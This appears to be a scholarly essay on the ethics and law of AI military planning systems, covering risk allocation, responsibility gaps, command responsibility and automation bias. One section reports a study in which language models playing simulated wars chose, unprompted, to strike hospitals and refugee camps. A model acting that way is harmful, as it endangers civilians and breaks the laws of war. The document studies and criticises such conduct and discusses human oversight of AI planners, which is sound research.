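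McMahan gives two main reasons for soldiers to accept more danger. First, taking risks is their job, as it is for police officers and firefighters. He thinks this applies to most conscripts too, though perhaps not to those conscripted unjustly. Second, killing is morally different from letting die. Soldiers who call in artillery to save themselves kill the people in the building, whereas soldiers who go in on foot let themselves face a danger that the enemy created.

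A program that counts only total deaths leaves out who causes them. Suppose the army's own shells would kill all 25 of Plan B's civilian victims, while enemy fire during a slower crossing would kill five of Plan A's 10. On McMahan's view, the army has a stronger reason to avoid the deaths it would cause itself, so the score would need to weight those deaths separately.

It also matters whether the civilians stand to gain from the operation. McMahan imagines a government that imprisons 100 civilians and intends to kill 50 of them at random. An intervening army can stop the killings with an attack that will kill five of the prisoners, or with one that will kill five neutral bystanders. He thinks the army should choose the attack that kills prisoners. Each prisoner's chance of survival would rise from 50% to 95%, while the bystanders would gain nothing. People who benefit from an operation may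 therefore have to bear some of its risks.

In a war of humanitarian intervention, the people being rescued benefit from the fighting, which gives soldiers some reason to let them bear part of the danger. McMahan still condemns NATO's tactics in Kosovo, because they shifted all the danger away from the soldiers, not just part of it. In a war of national defence the soldiers benefit too, so they can't use this reason to justify endangering their own country's civilians.

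The townspeople at the crossing could be the army's fellow citizens, people it has come to rescue, or residents of a neutral country. Plan B would kill the same number in each case, but on McMahan's view, the moral judgment would depend on who they are. If they are bystanders, killing 15 civilians to save 15 soldiers is wrong on this view, because people generally may not save themselves by killing an equal number of innocent bystanders. The program scores that trade as a tie when w is 1.

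McMahan allows an exception when keeping soldiers alive is necessary to win a just war, and so to prevent more wrongful killing later. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, whom McMahan cites, similarly suggests that the attacking force's security may be part of its military goals. Saving soldiers almost always helps an army a little in later battles, so a planning program could use this reasoning to justify nearly every plan that shifted risk to civilians. The 15 soldiers at the crossing are less than 1% of the force, and someone would have to show that their survival mattered to the outcome of the war.

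McMahan concludes that the existing principles don't settle how to divide danger between soldiers and civilians. An attack may have only a military target, cause proportionate harm and achieve its aim with the fewest deaths overall. Another attack might kill no civilians but four more soldiers. A planning system could therefore pass every test in traditional just war theory without settling which of the two attacks to order.

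### A limit on the risk to civilians

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) propose a standard for autonomous weapons, which could spare an attacker's soldiers by replacing them in combat. The weapons must expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth.

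Simpson and Müller defend these conditions with an example about public safety. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by making one million people five times as likely to die as before. They find the second policy objectionable because it sacrifices some people's safety for the benefit of others.

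Some argue that a policy is acceptable if it removes a risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, because everybody is safer even though the result is unequal. They argue that an autonomous weapon can be fair in the same way if it removes the danger to one side's soldiers and reduces the danger to the other side's civilians.

If the same conditions applied to planning systems, Plan B would fail the first one. It would cause 25 expected deaths in the town, compared with 10 under the human staff's plan. Saving 15 soldiers would not change this, because Simpson and Müller deny that soldiers may reduce their own risk by increasing the risk to civilians.

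Their first condition is a good minimum for a planning system, but a planner could meet it easily if the human army it replaced was careless with civilians' lives. An average can also hide a transfer of risk. If the human plan would kill five people in each of two districts, and the machine's plan would kill eight in the first and none in the second, the total falls from ten to eight, but the residents of the first district are worse off, like the million people in the public safety example. The planner should therefore report the risk to each group of civilians, not only to the town as a whole.

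The second condition is harder to apply to a planning system, because such a system sends people into battle as well as machines. A slow assault without artillery might kill only five civilians but 300 of the attacking soldiers. If the system had to keep the risk to civilians as low as technically possible, it would have to order that assault. The condition therefore needs some limit on the danger human soldiers must accept, which Margalit, Walzer and their critics debated.

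### Enemy soldiers

Enemy soldiers are the easiest people to leave out of the score, because the law generally allows an army to kill them and their deaths don't count toward proportionality in traditional just war theory. A program built on that view would rate killing 300 of them at the crossing no worse than killing 150.

McMahan thinks that even harm to a wrongdoer must be proportionate. In his example, someone who can avoid a painful pinch only by killing the person about to inflict it must put up with the pinch, although the pincher is in the wrong. Narrow proportionality limits harm to people who have become liable to it, usually through responsibility for a threat. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who aren't liable, such as bystanders. It is stricter because the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm inflicted.

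Narrow proportionality can allow defenders to kill several aggressors to save one innocent person. If the enemy had started an unjust war, Plan B's 150 additional enemy deaths might be permissible, considered on their own, because they saved 15 defenders. But if the army using the planner was the aggressor, the soldiers on the far bank would be defending themselves and wouldn't be liable to attack. The forecasts would be the same in both cases, and a government is unlikely to tell its planning system that its own side is the aggressor. The law avoids this difficulty by giving soldiers on both sides the same rights and duties in battle.

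Some killing can be disproportionate even against an aggressor. McMahan describes a soldier on the unjust side who is morally innocent and will almost certainly not contribute significantly to the war. It might be right to capture him but wrong to kill him, unless he became a serious threat while resisting capture.

Needless killing is also wrong for a less controversial reason. Hurka (2014) explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* that a necessity condition forbids acts in war that cause unnecessary harm. Imagine a Plan C that surrounds the enemy garrison and gives it time to surrender. It has the same chance of success as Plan A and kills the same number of friendly soldiers and civilians, but it kills 50 enemy soldiers instead of 150. A program that gave enemy lives no weight would rank the two plans equally, and one that rewarded killing enemy soldiers would choose Plan A. A program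 that gave enemy lives even a tiny positive weight would choose Plan C.

A score that counted all enemy soldiers who are out of the fight would be better than one that counted only the dead, because prisoners can't return to battle either while their captors hold them. The score would also have to value prisoners' lives. Prisoners need guards, food and transport, and a program that counted those demands but not the prisoners' lives could still rank killing above capture.

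The law forbids ordering that there be no survivors, and it protects enemies who are wounded or surrendering. A planner could formally comply with these rules yet make them hard for soldiers to follow. If it sends every vehicle forward and assigns nobody to guard prisoners or collect the wounded, an infantry company has a strong incentive not to accept a surrender.

Simpson and Müller quote a case from the philosopher Rob Sparrow in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. An operational-level planner is more likely to kill surrendering soldiers by mistake, because its information is late. It might order a bombardment for six o'clock on a position whose defenders surrendered at ten to six. Human headquarters make such mistakes too, but the troops on the spot can call and ask for the guns to stop. Any planning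 system would need to accept that request immediately, without first calculating how the delay would affect its timetable.

### How language models chose targets

Drinkall's October 2025 study tested which priorities language models show when they are given no explicit weights. It covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, a single model played six invented countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets, five hit facilities with both military and civilian uses, such as ports and power stations, and five hit civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

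Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to every strike on a dual-use or civilian target by averaging three historical cases. For example, a strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
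| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models occasionally attacked civilian targets, though these attacks were a small share of their actions. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and even LLaMA-3.1's average number of such attacks was about 1.4% of that maximum. But at that rate, a planner that issued thousands of orders would order dozens of attacks on places such as hospitals and refugee camps.

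The difference in the number of civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either. The region made little difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets. Drinkall concludes that an armed force choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The difference between models supports this, since a buyer who compared them only on speed or planning skill could unknowingly have chosen one that attacked civilians much more often.

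The average expected death toll from the models' strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also rose during the conflicts, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Proportionality can allow more civilian harm when the military stakes are higher, so this rise isn't necessarily a fault. But higher stakes can't justify aiming at a refugee camp, and Drinkall found that strikes on civilian targets also became more frequent later in the simulations.

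He acknowledges that the design may have encouraged violence, because half of the available actions were strikes. The death tolls were rough estimates that ignored the time of day, warnings and the number of people nearby. He had no human players for comparison, so it's unclear from the study whether officers given the same list would have done better. The models were also general-purpose, not adapted for military use, and their makers have since released newer ones. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of what a current military system would do.

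Drinkall's study is still good evidence that a model can choose unlawful targets without anyone asking it to. Mavi and colleagues (2025), whose work Drinkall discusses, instead gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. A planning system could refuse every such order and still propose attacking a hospital in the tenth turn of a long conflict. Testers would have to run the system through whole campaigns and record who died under its plans, including enemy soldiers, whose deaths Drinkall did not count.

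## Who is responsible for a plan that no person made?

When a military plan fails badly, people look for someone to answer for it, such as the general who approved it or the officer who gave her false information. If an unsupervised AI made the plan, they might find nobody. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should take responsibility for the harm, but it would be unfair to blame anyone.

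### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the common view that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. People usually apply the same view to machines. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who used it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

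This view is harder to apply to machines that learn. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay wasn't a simple defect either, since a program that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

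Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this reasoning to war, using his case of the autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Together, the two papers support the following argument:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over some of the things a learning machine does.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
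4. It is wrong to fight by a method that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow defends the second premise by considering the programmers and the commanding officer. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, and the more it learns from experience, the less its choices reflect their work. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks that when a machine really chooses its own targets, it eventually becomes unfair to blame the officer for choices he didn't control.

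Sparrow argues that blaming a machine makes sense only if punishing it does, and that punishment requires the machine to suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are too young to bear responsibility for what they do.

Sparrow defends the last premise by arguing that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He also argues that the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He accepts that wartime accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to methods of fighting that regularly do so.

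### Does the argument work for a plan?

The first premise is ambiguous about what people must foresee. Suppose tests show that one in 50 of an AI planner's plans contains a serious error. An army that uses it for 200 plans should expect about four bad ones, without knowing which. Nobody is responsible if responsibility requires foreseeing the particular disaster, but everyone who read the test results could be if foreseeing disasters of that kind is enough. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate question. For AI military planners it is probably the main question, because officials spend months deciding, with advice, whether to field a system.

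The second premise is weaker for plans than for weapons. A weapon may do its damage in seconds, but a campaign lasts weeks, and the units in it report when something goes wrong. A commander with a decision-support system can use those weeks to change the plan. Nobody can do this with an unsupervised planner, but only because somebody chose to field it without supervision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits a pedestrian, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, officials who removed every means of stopping a planner can't excuse themselves by saying they couldn't stop it.

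Simpson and Müller make a related reply to the comparison with child soldiers. They argue that the adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it. This reply is strongest when the AI planner is incompetent. If it plans better than human generals, fielding it may not be negligent, which makes it harder to blame the people who fielded it.

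Many people also contribute to a military plan, which spreads responsibility even when no AI is involved. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of airstrikes that kill civilians. The specialist who estimates the casualties may feel that the commander pressured them into giving an unrealistic number, while the commander believes that the information was good, so everyone can conclude that the fault lies elsewhere. Bo argues that AI involves even more people, including those who label the data and those who train and test the system.

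In such cases, each person often has only a little control and foresight. Several small faults can together cause a disaster far out of proportion to any of them. A careful investigation can do more about this problem than about a complete gap in responsibility.

The third premise applies to AI planners at least as well as to weapons. An army could delete the software, but a dead soldier's parents would have little reason to regard that as punishment. The fourth premise may be even stronger for plans. Sparrow was writing about people killed by a machine, but many of those who die because of a plan are the army's own soldiers, killed by the enemy. Their families want to know who put the brigade there, and they have a strong claim to an answer because their own government gave the order.

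### Approval that settles nothing

Requiring a person to approve the plan doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Simpson imagines a ship's defence system modelled on the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The imaginary version has to hit 1,000 targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop but has no time to judge any of the targets. Simpson doubts that she is responsible for the strikes in a way that would justify holding her liable for mistakes. The armed force might find the arrangement convenient because it could protect itself by blaming her, which Simpson calls exploitative.

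Simpson thinks commanders can end up in a similar position even when they have more time to decide. If a system recommends an unpredictably brilliant plan, the plan will look bad by ordinary military principles. The commander can rely only on the system's general record, and the people who developed, tested and approved the system were mainly responsible for establishing that record. Simpson absolves her of blame for the results as long as she follows the guidance on using the system, and instead holds responsible the officials and institutions that authorise and regulate it.

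Simpson extends this to unsurprising plans and concludes that commanders would also lose their claim to praise. Armies have celebrated generals such as Napoleon for centuries. Simpson expects a "post-heroic era" in which leadership survives among soldiers who still face danger, but not at the operational level.

His argument is convincing for the operator with the button, but less so for a headquarters with three days to study a plan. Even in a very strange plan, a general can check whether the fuel will last, whether a bridge can carry tanks and whether each brigade has a way out. She may also know something that the system doesn't. If she overlooks an obvious flaw, the ministry's approval of the software is a poor excuse.

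The commander can't easily check the forecast that the strange plan will defeat the enemy, and Simpson is probably right that the institution should bear most of the responsibility for that forecast. Her share therefore depends on what she could reasonably have checked. If her superiors give her 20 minutes to read a 300-page order, they reduce her share and increase their own. If the planner is unsupervised, no commander approves the plan, so the people who authorised the planner can't point to anyone else's approval.

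### Can a death be nobody's fault?

Simpson holds that some person or institution is always responsible for what a military AI does, but that sometimes nobody is to blame. He and Müller explain the difference with the example of a bridge. Engineers must build it to a certain tolerance level, meaning the conditions it has to withstand. If it collapses under a permitted load because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because a driver takes a seven-ton truck over it when the limit is five tons, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a flood that occurs once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

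For some products, a single failure reveals very little. Simpson and Müller use the example of a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one in 1,000 patients. Regulators can't judge from one patient's hallucinations whether the drug meets that standard; they need results from many patients. The company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

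Similarly, Simpson and Müller accept that a robot that met their conditions on risk might permissibly attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, with no one to blame for those deaths. They regard such deaths as an ordinary feature of useful but dangerous technology, and consider a responsibility gap tolerable if the risk to non-combatants falls. This view has a lot in its favor, because a family probably gains more from their son's survival than from knowing whom to blame for his death.

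It is hard to show that the harm has fallen. A drug may be given to thousands of patients, but an army may fight only a few campaigns in a generation. If a planner succeeded in five out of five independent campaigns, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. It would need about 300 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 1%. Simulations can provide enough trials only if they are realistic. Until an army has good evidence, it can't treat a failed campaign like the 300-year flood.

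The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that gaps in responsibility caused by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist when human soldiers attack the wrong target by mistake. Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly punish intended harm, and partly to governments' lack of interest in pursuing cases of unintended harm. She sees the failure to hold people accountable for human mistakes as a reason to improve the system rather than as a standard for judging machines.

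Blame can also prevent future harm. Simpson and Müller concede that the law might reasonably be stricter than morality and make someone liable for every failure, because this would encourage people to prevent unjust deaths. A supplier that had to pay whenever its planner caused certain harms would have reason to look for errors that the official tests missed.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

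Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. A defence minister, for example, might sign such a commitment before the army started using its AI planner.

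This would give the families a named person to hold responsible, and it answers much of Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the minister would have volunteered. It might also make her more careful about which planner she approved. But someone can accept the consequences of a wrong without having committed it, as when a friend pays another person's speeding fine. If the minister took every reasonable precaution, punishing her would satisfy the commitment without making her guilty. She might also have left office by the time the plan failed. A blank cheque therefore works better as a promise to resign, explain and compensate than as a basis for prison.

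The state can promise to pay compensation, publish an account and change its methods, and it can keep that promise long after everyone involved has retired. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines whether what an intelligent weapon does counts as an "act" for the purposes of individual and state responsibility. This should be less of a problem for an AI planner that directs human soldiers, because the soldiers' attacks are plainly acts of the state's forces.

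When the state is held responsible, however, taxpayers pay the compensation, and the officials who made the mistake may lose nothing. International humanitarian law also rarely covers soldiers whose own army wastes their lives on a bad plan, so they would need a remedy in their own country's law. The state's responsibility should therefore supplement the responsibility of particular officials, not replace it.

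### Command responsibility in law

International law already makes commanders answer for some crimes they didn't order. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I were the first treaty provisions to set out this doctrine, known as command responsibility. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who knew about it, or had information from which they should have known, and failed to do what they feasibly could. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes command responsibility a basis for individual criminal guilt.

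Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) sets out three main elements of command responsibility under the Rome Statute. There must be a superior and a subordinate. The superior must have known about the subordinate's crimes or, if a military commander, should have known. The superior must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

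Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that the doctrine of command responsibility can apply to autonomous weapons. A commander can withdraw such a weapon, replace it, or restrict where and when it operates, much as she can with soldiers. They also think it is enough for the machine to carry out the physical part of a crime, such as attacking civilians, even though it can't have a guilty mind.

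Spadaro (2023) disagrees in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. She points out that commanders can withdraw or restrict any weapon, and that this doesn't make a missile a subordinate. The law requires the superior to have had effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes or refer them to the authorities. A commander can't discipline a program or send it for trial. The doctrine also depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and most crimes require a mental element that a machine lacks. Spadaro's reading fits the existing law better. The doctrine still applies to human programmers and operators who commit crimes, and to superiors who fail to stop them.

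An unsupervised planner fits even less well, because it would replace the superior rather than the subordinate. The International Criminal Court's judges have treated the power to issue orders, reassign units and send forces into battle as signs of effective control. The planner would have these powers, but the court can try only human beings. The human general above it could argue that she had no practical ability to prevent the crimes, because nobody could stop the planner. A court might reply that keeping that ability was a reasonable measure she should have taken, but no court has decided the point. Colonels and captains would still be responsible for crimes by their own troops that they could have prevented.

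Criminal law may adapt. Bo expects prosecutors to focus more on failures to supervise, and courts to ask whether the accused could foresee the risk of unlawful harm. When she wrote, nobody had faced prosecution for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems. Even if the law does adapt, it won't cover most bad allocations of soldiers, because they aren't crimes.

### Following one failure back to its sources

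Suppose an army lets an unsupervised planner run a withdrawal. The planner orders a brigade to hold a town for ten days while two divisions escape, then to leave by the only bridge. A database lists the bridge's capacity as 70 tonnes, but that figure comes from a four-year-old survey, and a flood has since weakened the supports. On the sixth day, the brigade's engineers report the damage. The planner gives the survey more weight than their report and leaves a bridging unit at work elsewhere, although it could reach the river in two days. On the tenth day, the bridge collapses under the first tank to cross. The enemy shells the trapped brigade, killing 600 soldiers and 90 civilians.

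| Person | What they did | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Made the planner trust surveys over single reports from the field, because an enemy can fake reports | Some surveys would be out of date, though not which ones |
| Tester | Passed the planner after 2,000 simulated campaigns, all with accurate maps | No test had included an outdated map |
| Data supplier | Gave the bridge's limit and the date of the survey | The survey was old, but not that the planner ignored dates |
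| Commander | Set the aim of the withdrawal | The brigade had only one way out and, if the engineers' report reached her, the bridge was damaged |
| Minister | Authorised a planner that nobody could stop | Nobody would be able to correct an error, however early someone noticed it |

Nobody listed in the table knew enough beforehand to predict that this bridge would collapse, which looks like a responsibility gap on Matthias's account. But most of them could have known about a weakness that contributed to the collapse.

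The designer's rule was defensible if the company told the army about it. The tester's mistake is harder to excuse, because outdated maps are common in war. But if the ministry's specification called only for tests with accurate maps, much of the blame belongs to the officials who wrote it. This follows Simpson and Müller's division of duties, in which public authorities set the standard, engineers build a system that meets it, and commanders use the system within its limits. The data supplier seems to have done its job.

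The commander couldn't have moved the bridging unit, though she could have objected earlier to running the operation through a system she had no power to stop. The minister bears the largest share of the responsibility. Human engineers found the error with four days to spare, and the army had the equipment to fix it, but the brigade was lost because no person had the authority to act on the report. Even without knowing anything about bridges, the minister could have foreseen that some mistake would happen and that nobody could correct it.

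With a decision-support system, more of the blame would fall on the commander, because she would have approved a plan with a single exit. If she had then ignored the engineers' report, she couldn't have blamed the planner. If the bridge had been sound until an extraordinary earthquake destroyed it on the ninth day, perhaps nobody would be to blame under either system.

An inquiry could easily pick the wrong person. The brigade commander knew about the damage and sent the tank across anyway, under fire and with no other way out. Bo describes research showing that people kept blaming pilots for aviation accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The brigade commander would be in much the same position.

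### What would an inquiry need?

Investigators would need the exact version of the planner that the army used, its settings, and a timed record of all the information it received. Without the times, they couldn't tell whether the engineers' report arrived before or after the planner assigned the bridging unit. They would also need the alternative plans, their scores, and the weights the planner gave to losses and delay.

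They could then run the planner again with the bridge's correct limit. If it moved the bridging unit in nearly every run, the old survey probably explains the failure. If it still left the unit in place, something else was wrong. Such tests matter because, as Matthias noted, people can't read what a neural network has learned and have to judge it by what it does with the inputs they give it. A planner that keeps learning during the war would have to save copies of itself, or the version that made the mistake would no longer exist.

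The software's records wouldn't show what people knew. To find that out, the inquiry would need the test reports, the supplier's warnings, the ministry's specification and the minister's written reasons for having no means of stopping the planner. It would also need messages from the field, including those that never reached the commander. An independent body should keep copies of all this, because the company and the ministry would both have reasons to get rid of damaging records.

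Even with complete records, the inquiry couldn't prove that the brigade would have survived under a human general, though it could establish that the minister took an unreasonable risk.

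## Does human supervision restrain a planning system in practice?

In the withdrawal that ended at the broken bridge, a commander using a decision-support system could have acted on the engineers' report. But she might not have, because people who oversee machines often let through mistakes they could have caught.

### What a supervisor needs

To restrain a planning system, a supervisor has to understand its plan well enough to find a serious flaw and have time to look for one. She also has to know what else the army could do and be able to refuse the plan without being penalized.

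Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) acknowledges a worry that an AI's tidy text may hide unsettled priorities that a human staff would have exposed by arguing. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan who used language models in real campaign planning makes a similar point in War on the Rocks. In his experience, failure usually comes from not imposing priorities when an army can't meet all its objectives, and a good synthesis doesn't impose them. For example, an order could assign the same engineers to two crossings in clear paragraphs forty pages apart.

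Lack of time makes such errors harder to find. Suppose five of the 500 assignments in an order are wrong. A staff that has a 90% chance of catching each error still has a 41% chance of missing at least one. If haste cuts the chance of catching each error to 60%, the chance of missing at least one rises to 92%.

When one program writes all the options, it can leave a commander without a real alternative. All three plans the general saw sent the 3rd Brigade on the diversion. She could ask for a fourth, but the same program might write it too.

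Rejecting the software's plan is risky for a supervisor's career. If she overrules the software and loses, she has to explain why she ignored it, but if she approves its plan and loses, she can point to the software's record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Letting a plan run counts as inaction when the plan takes effect unless somebody vetoes it.

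In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft that the system had misidentified. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, write that the soldiers had a veto but were unwilling to use it against what they took to be the computer's better judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to the army's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

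### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what it fails to report, when checking for oneself would have worked better. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the best-known experiment on it, from the late 1990s. In it, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

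| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the six unannounced events | 59% | 97% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | Not applicable |
| Responded correctly to the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Responded correctly overall | 89% | 84% |

The aid improved performance overall, but it also caused mistakes that people working alone almost never made.

The students made these mistakes even though they believed the aid was fallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Warning officers that a planner makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them check its work.

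French and Lindsay describe a small 1992 NASA study in which some flight crews used an automated checklist that called for shutting down one engine, although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of these crews shut down the less damaged engine, compared with a quarter of the crews using a paper checklist. In recordings, the crews with the automated checklist tended to discuss much less information before deciding.

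Horowitz and Kahn studied the same question using a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about the technology changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. The researchers infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

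However, many participants had good reason to change their answers when advised to, because they had got only about half of the practice rounds right, which is no better than guessing.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers if the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had been through extensive testing.

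This is the most encouraging result for supervision. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain it, but acknowledge they can't prove that. West Point selects its cadets, and the public took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a language model. The cadets also judged single aircraft, not plans.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are probably too high. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials. That is close to the expected total of easy rounds with AI advice, about 524, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept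 it.

Algorithm aversion matters because a supervisor who rejects good plans can do as much harm as one who approves bad ones. Suppose 10 of a planner's 100 plans are bad, and whenever a general rejects a plan, her staff writes a replacement that has a 20% chance of being bad. If she approves every plan, the army ends up with 10 bad ones. If she rejects four of the bad plans and nine good ones, it ends up with 8.6 bad plans on average. If she rejects the same four bad plans but 18 good ones, the average rises to 10.4, which is worse than if she had approved everything.

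Supervisors may also get worse at finding faults in plans as the planning system improves, because a long run of good plans leaves them badly prepared for a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Officers planning with language models

There is less evidence about officers who plan with AI, and none of it measures how many of the AI's errors they catch. The most relevant case is a wargame that Wilcox and Metcalf observed at the US Army War College in July 2025 and describe in *AI Command and Staff* (2026). One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even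 then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. One team in one game can't show how often this happens, and human staffs also cling to their first idea. But the failure matters for planning because the players had the information they needed to see the problem, and more time than anyone in the aircraft experiments, yet they started from the machine's plan instead of checking it.

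A planning system can also reduce the number of supervisors. In the experiment at the Command and General Staff College, a human staff of fourteen students did the mission analysis in about five hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents. The organisers rated the AI-assisted briefing at 60% of the human version's standard, or 90% if they left out slides that depended on maps and other graphics. It lacked risk assessments because the students' instructions to the agents had not covered them. A reviewer would have had to notice the omission, and people with the automated aid in Skitka's simulator were bad at noticing omissions.

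Automated mission analysis saves labour, but it leaves only two people who know the problem and can object to a bad plan, compared with 14 after a traditional analysis. The ratings don't measure this difference.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI in a way that avoids some of this. In an article for the Modern War Institute, three of its staff officers describe an exercise in which they discussed the operation themselves, then gave the transcript to an AI tool, which produced a first draft of the order in thirty minutes. The brigade wrote three complete orders, each in about 23 hours. The officers were well placed to spot errors because the draft was supposed to contain what they had just said. But the account comes from the people who used the tool, and it's unclear how many errors they found.

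### Gaza and Iran

Field evidence is harder to interpret, partly because people disagree about what happened. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. French and Lindsay attribute this to automation bias. They say that the ship's Aegis system classified the airliner as a fighter and nobody in the command crew disagreed. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The two accounts support opposite lessons, so the case is poor evidence for either.

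In Gaza, the Israeli army has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said officers had only seconds to decide on each target Lavender proposed. The army denied using AI to identify people as militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the report that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had chosen to accept.

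The absence of automation bias doesn't show that supervision worked. Suppose a commander allows strikes on anyone the system rates as at least 80% likely to be a combatant. Even if the ratings are accurate, one in five of the people rated at exactly 80% is not a combatant. Officers who follow the rule will approve strikes on these people even without automation bias, because the mistake is in the rule.

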